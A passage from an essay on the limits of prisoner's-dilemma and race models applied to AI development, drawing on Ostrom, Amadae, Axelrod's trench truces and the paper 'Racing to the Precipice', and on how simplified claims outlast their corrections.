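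This defence is limited because modellers state only the assumptions that seem worth stating. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, complained that users of the prisoner's dilemma treat people as trapped in it, in a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The prisoners can't talk because the investigators keep them apart, whereas people who share a fishery or a forest often can. People's ability to change their own situation varies from case to case, and Ostrom considered it a question for observation. The assumption that players can't change the rules doesn't appear in the payoff table, so it is easy to overlook. It is especially doubtful for AI companies and governments, since companies can lobby for a law and governments can build inspection systems.

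Amadae takes the criticism further in Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, arguing that people have come to see ruthless competition as the only rational choice and now see AI the same way. Amadae reports that students in Finland, a high-trust society, cooperate when they meet the prisoner's dilemma. If so, they may value fairness or each other's welfare, in which case the stated payoffs aren't their real ones. That is a good reason to doubt the prisoner's dilemma label, but it doesn't refute game theory. A reader made a similar point in the comments, saying that the theory doesn't prescribe defection and can be used to show how much better cooperation would be.

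Corrections also have to reach the people who learned the original claim. Axelrod's account of the trench truces relied on computer tournaments in which the winning strategy, tit for tat, began by cooperating and then copied the other player's last move. Later simulations often favoured nastier strategies, and by 2015 even sympathetic theorists had largely rejected the details of his analysis. Northcott and Alexandrova found that many textbooks still used the truces as a prime example of the prisoner's dilemma.

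The AI models could also spread further than their evidence, because "information makes races dangerous" is easier to remember than a corrected version in which the effect depends on how decisive the race is. Authors can reduce this problem by stating the most important condition prominently, as the journal version of *Racing to the Precipice* did in its abstract.
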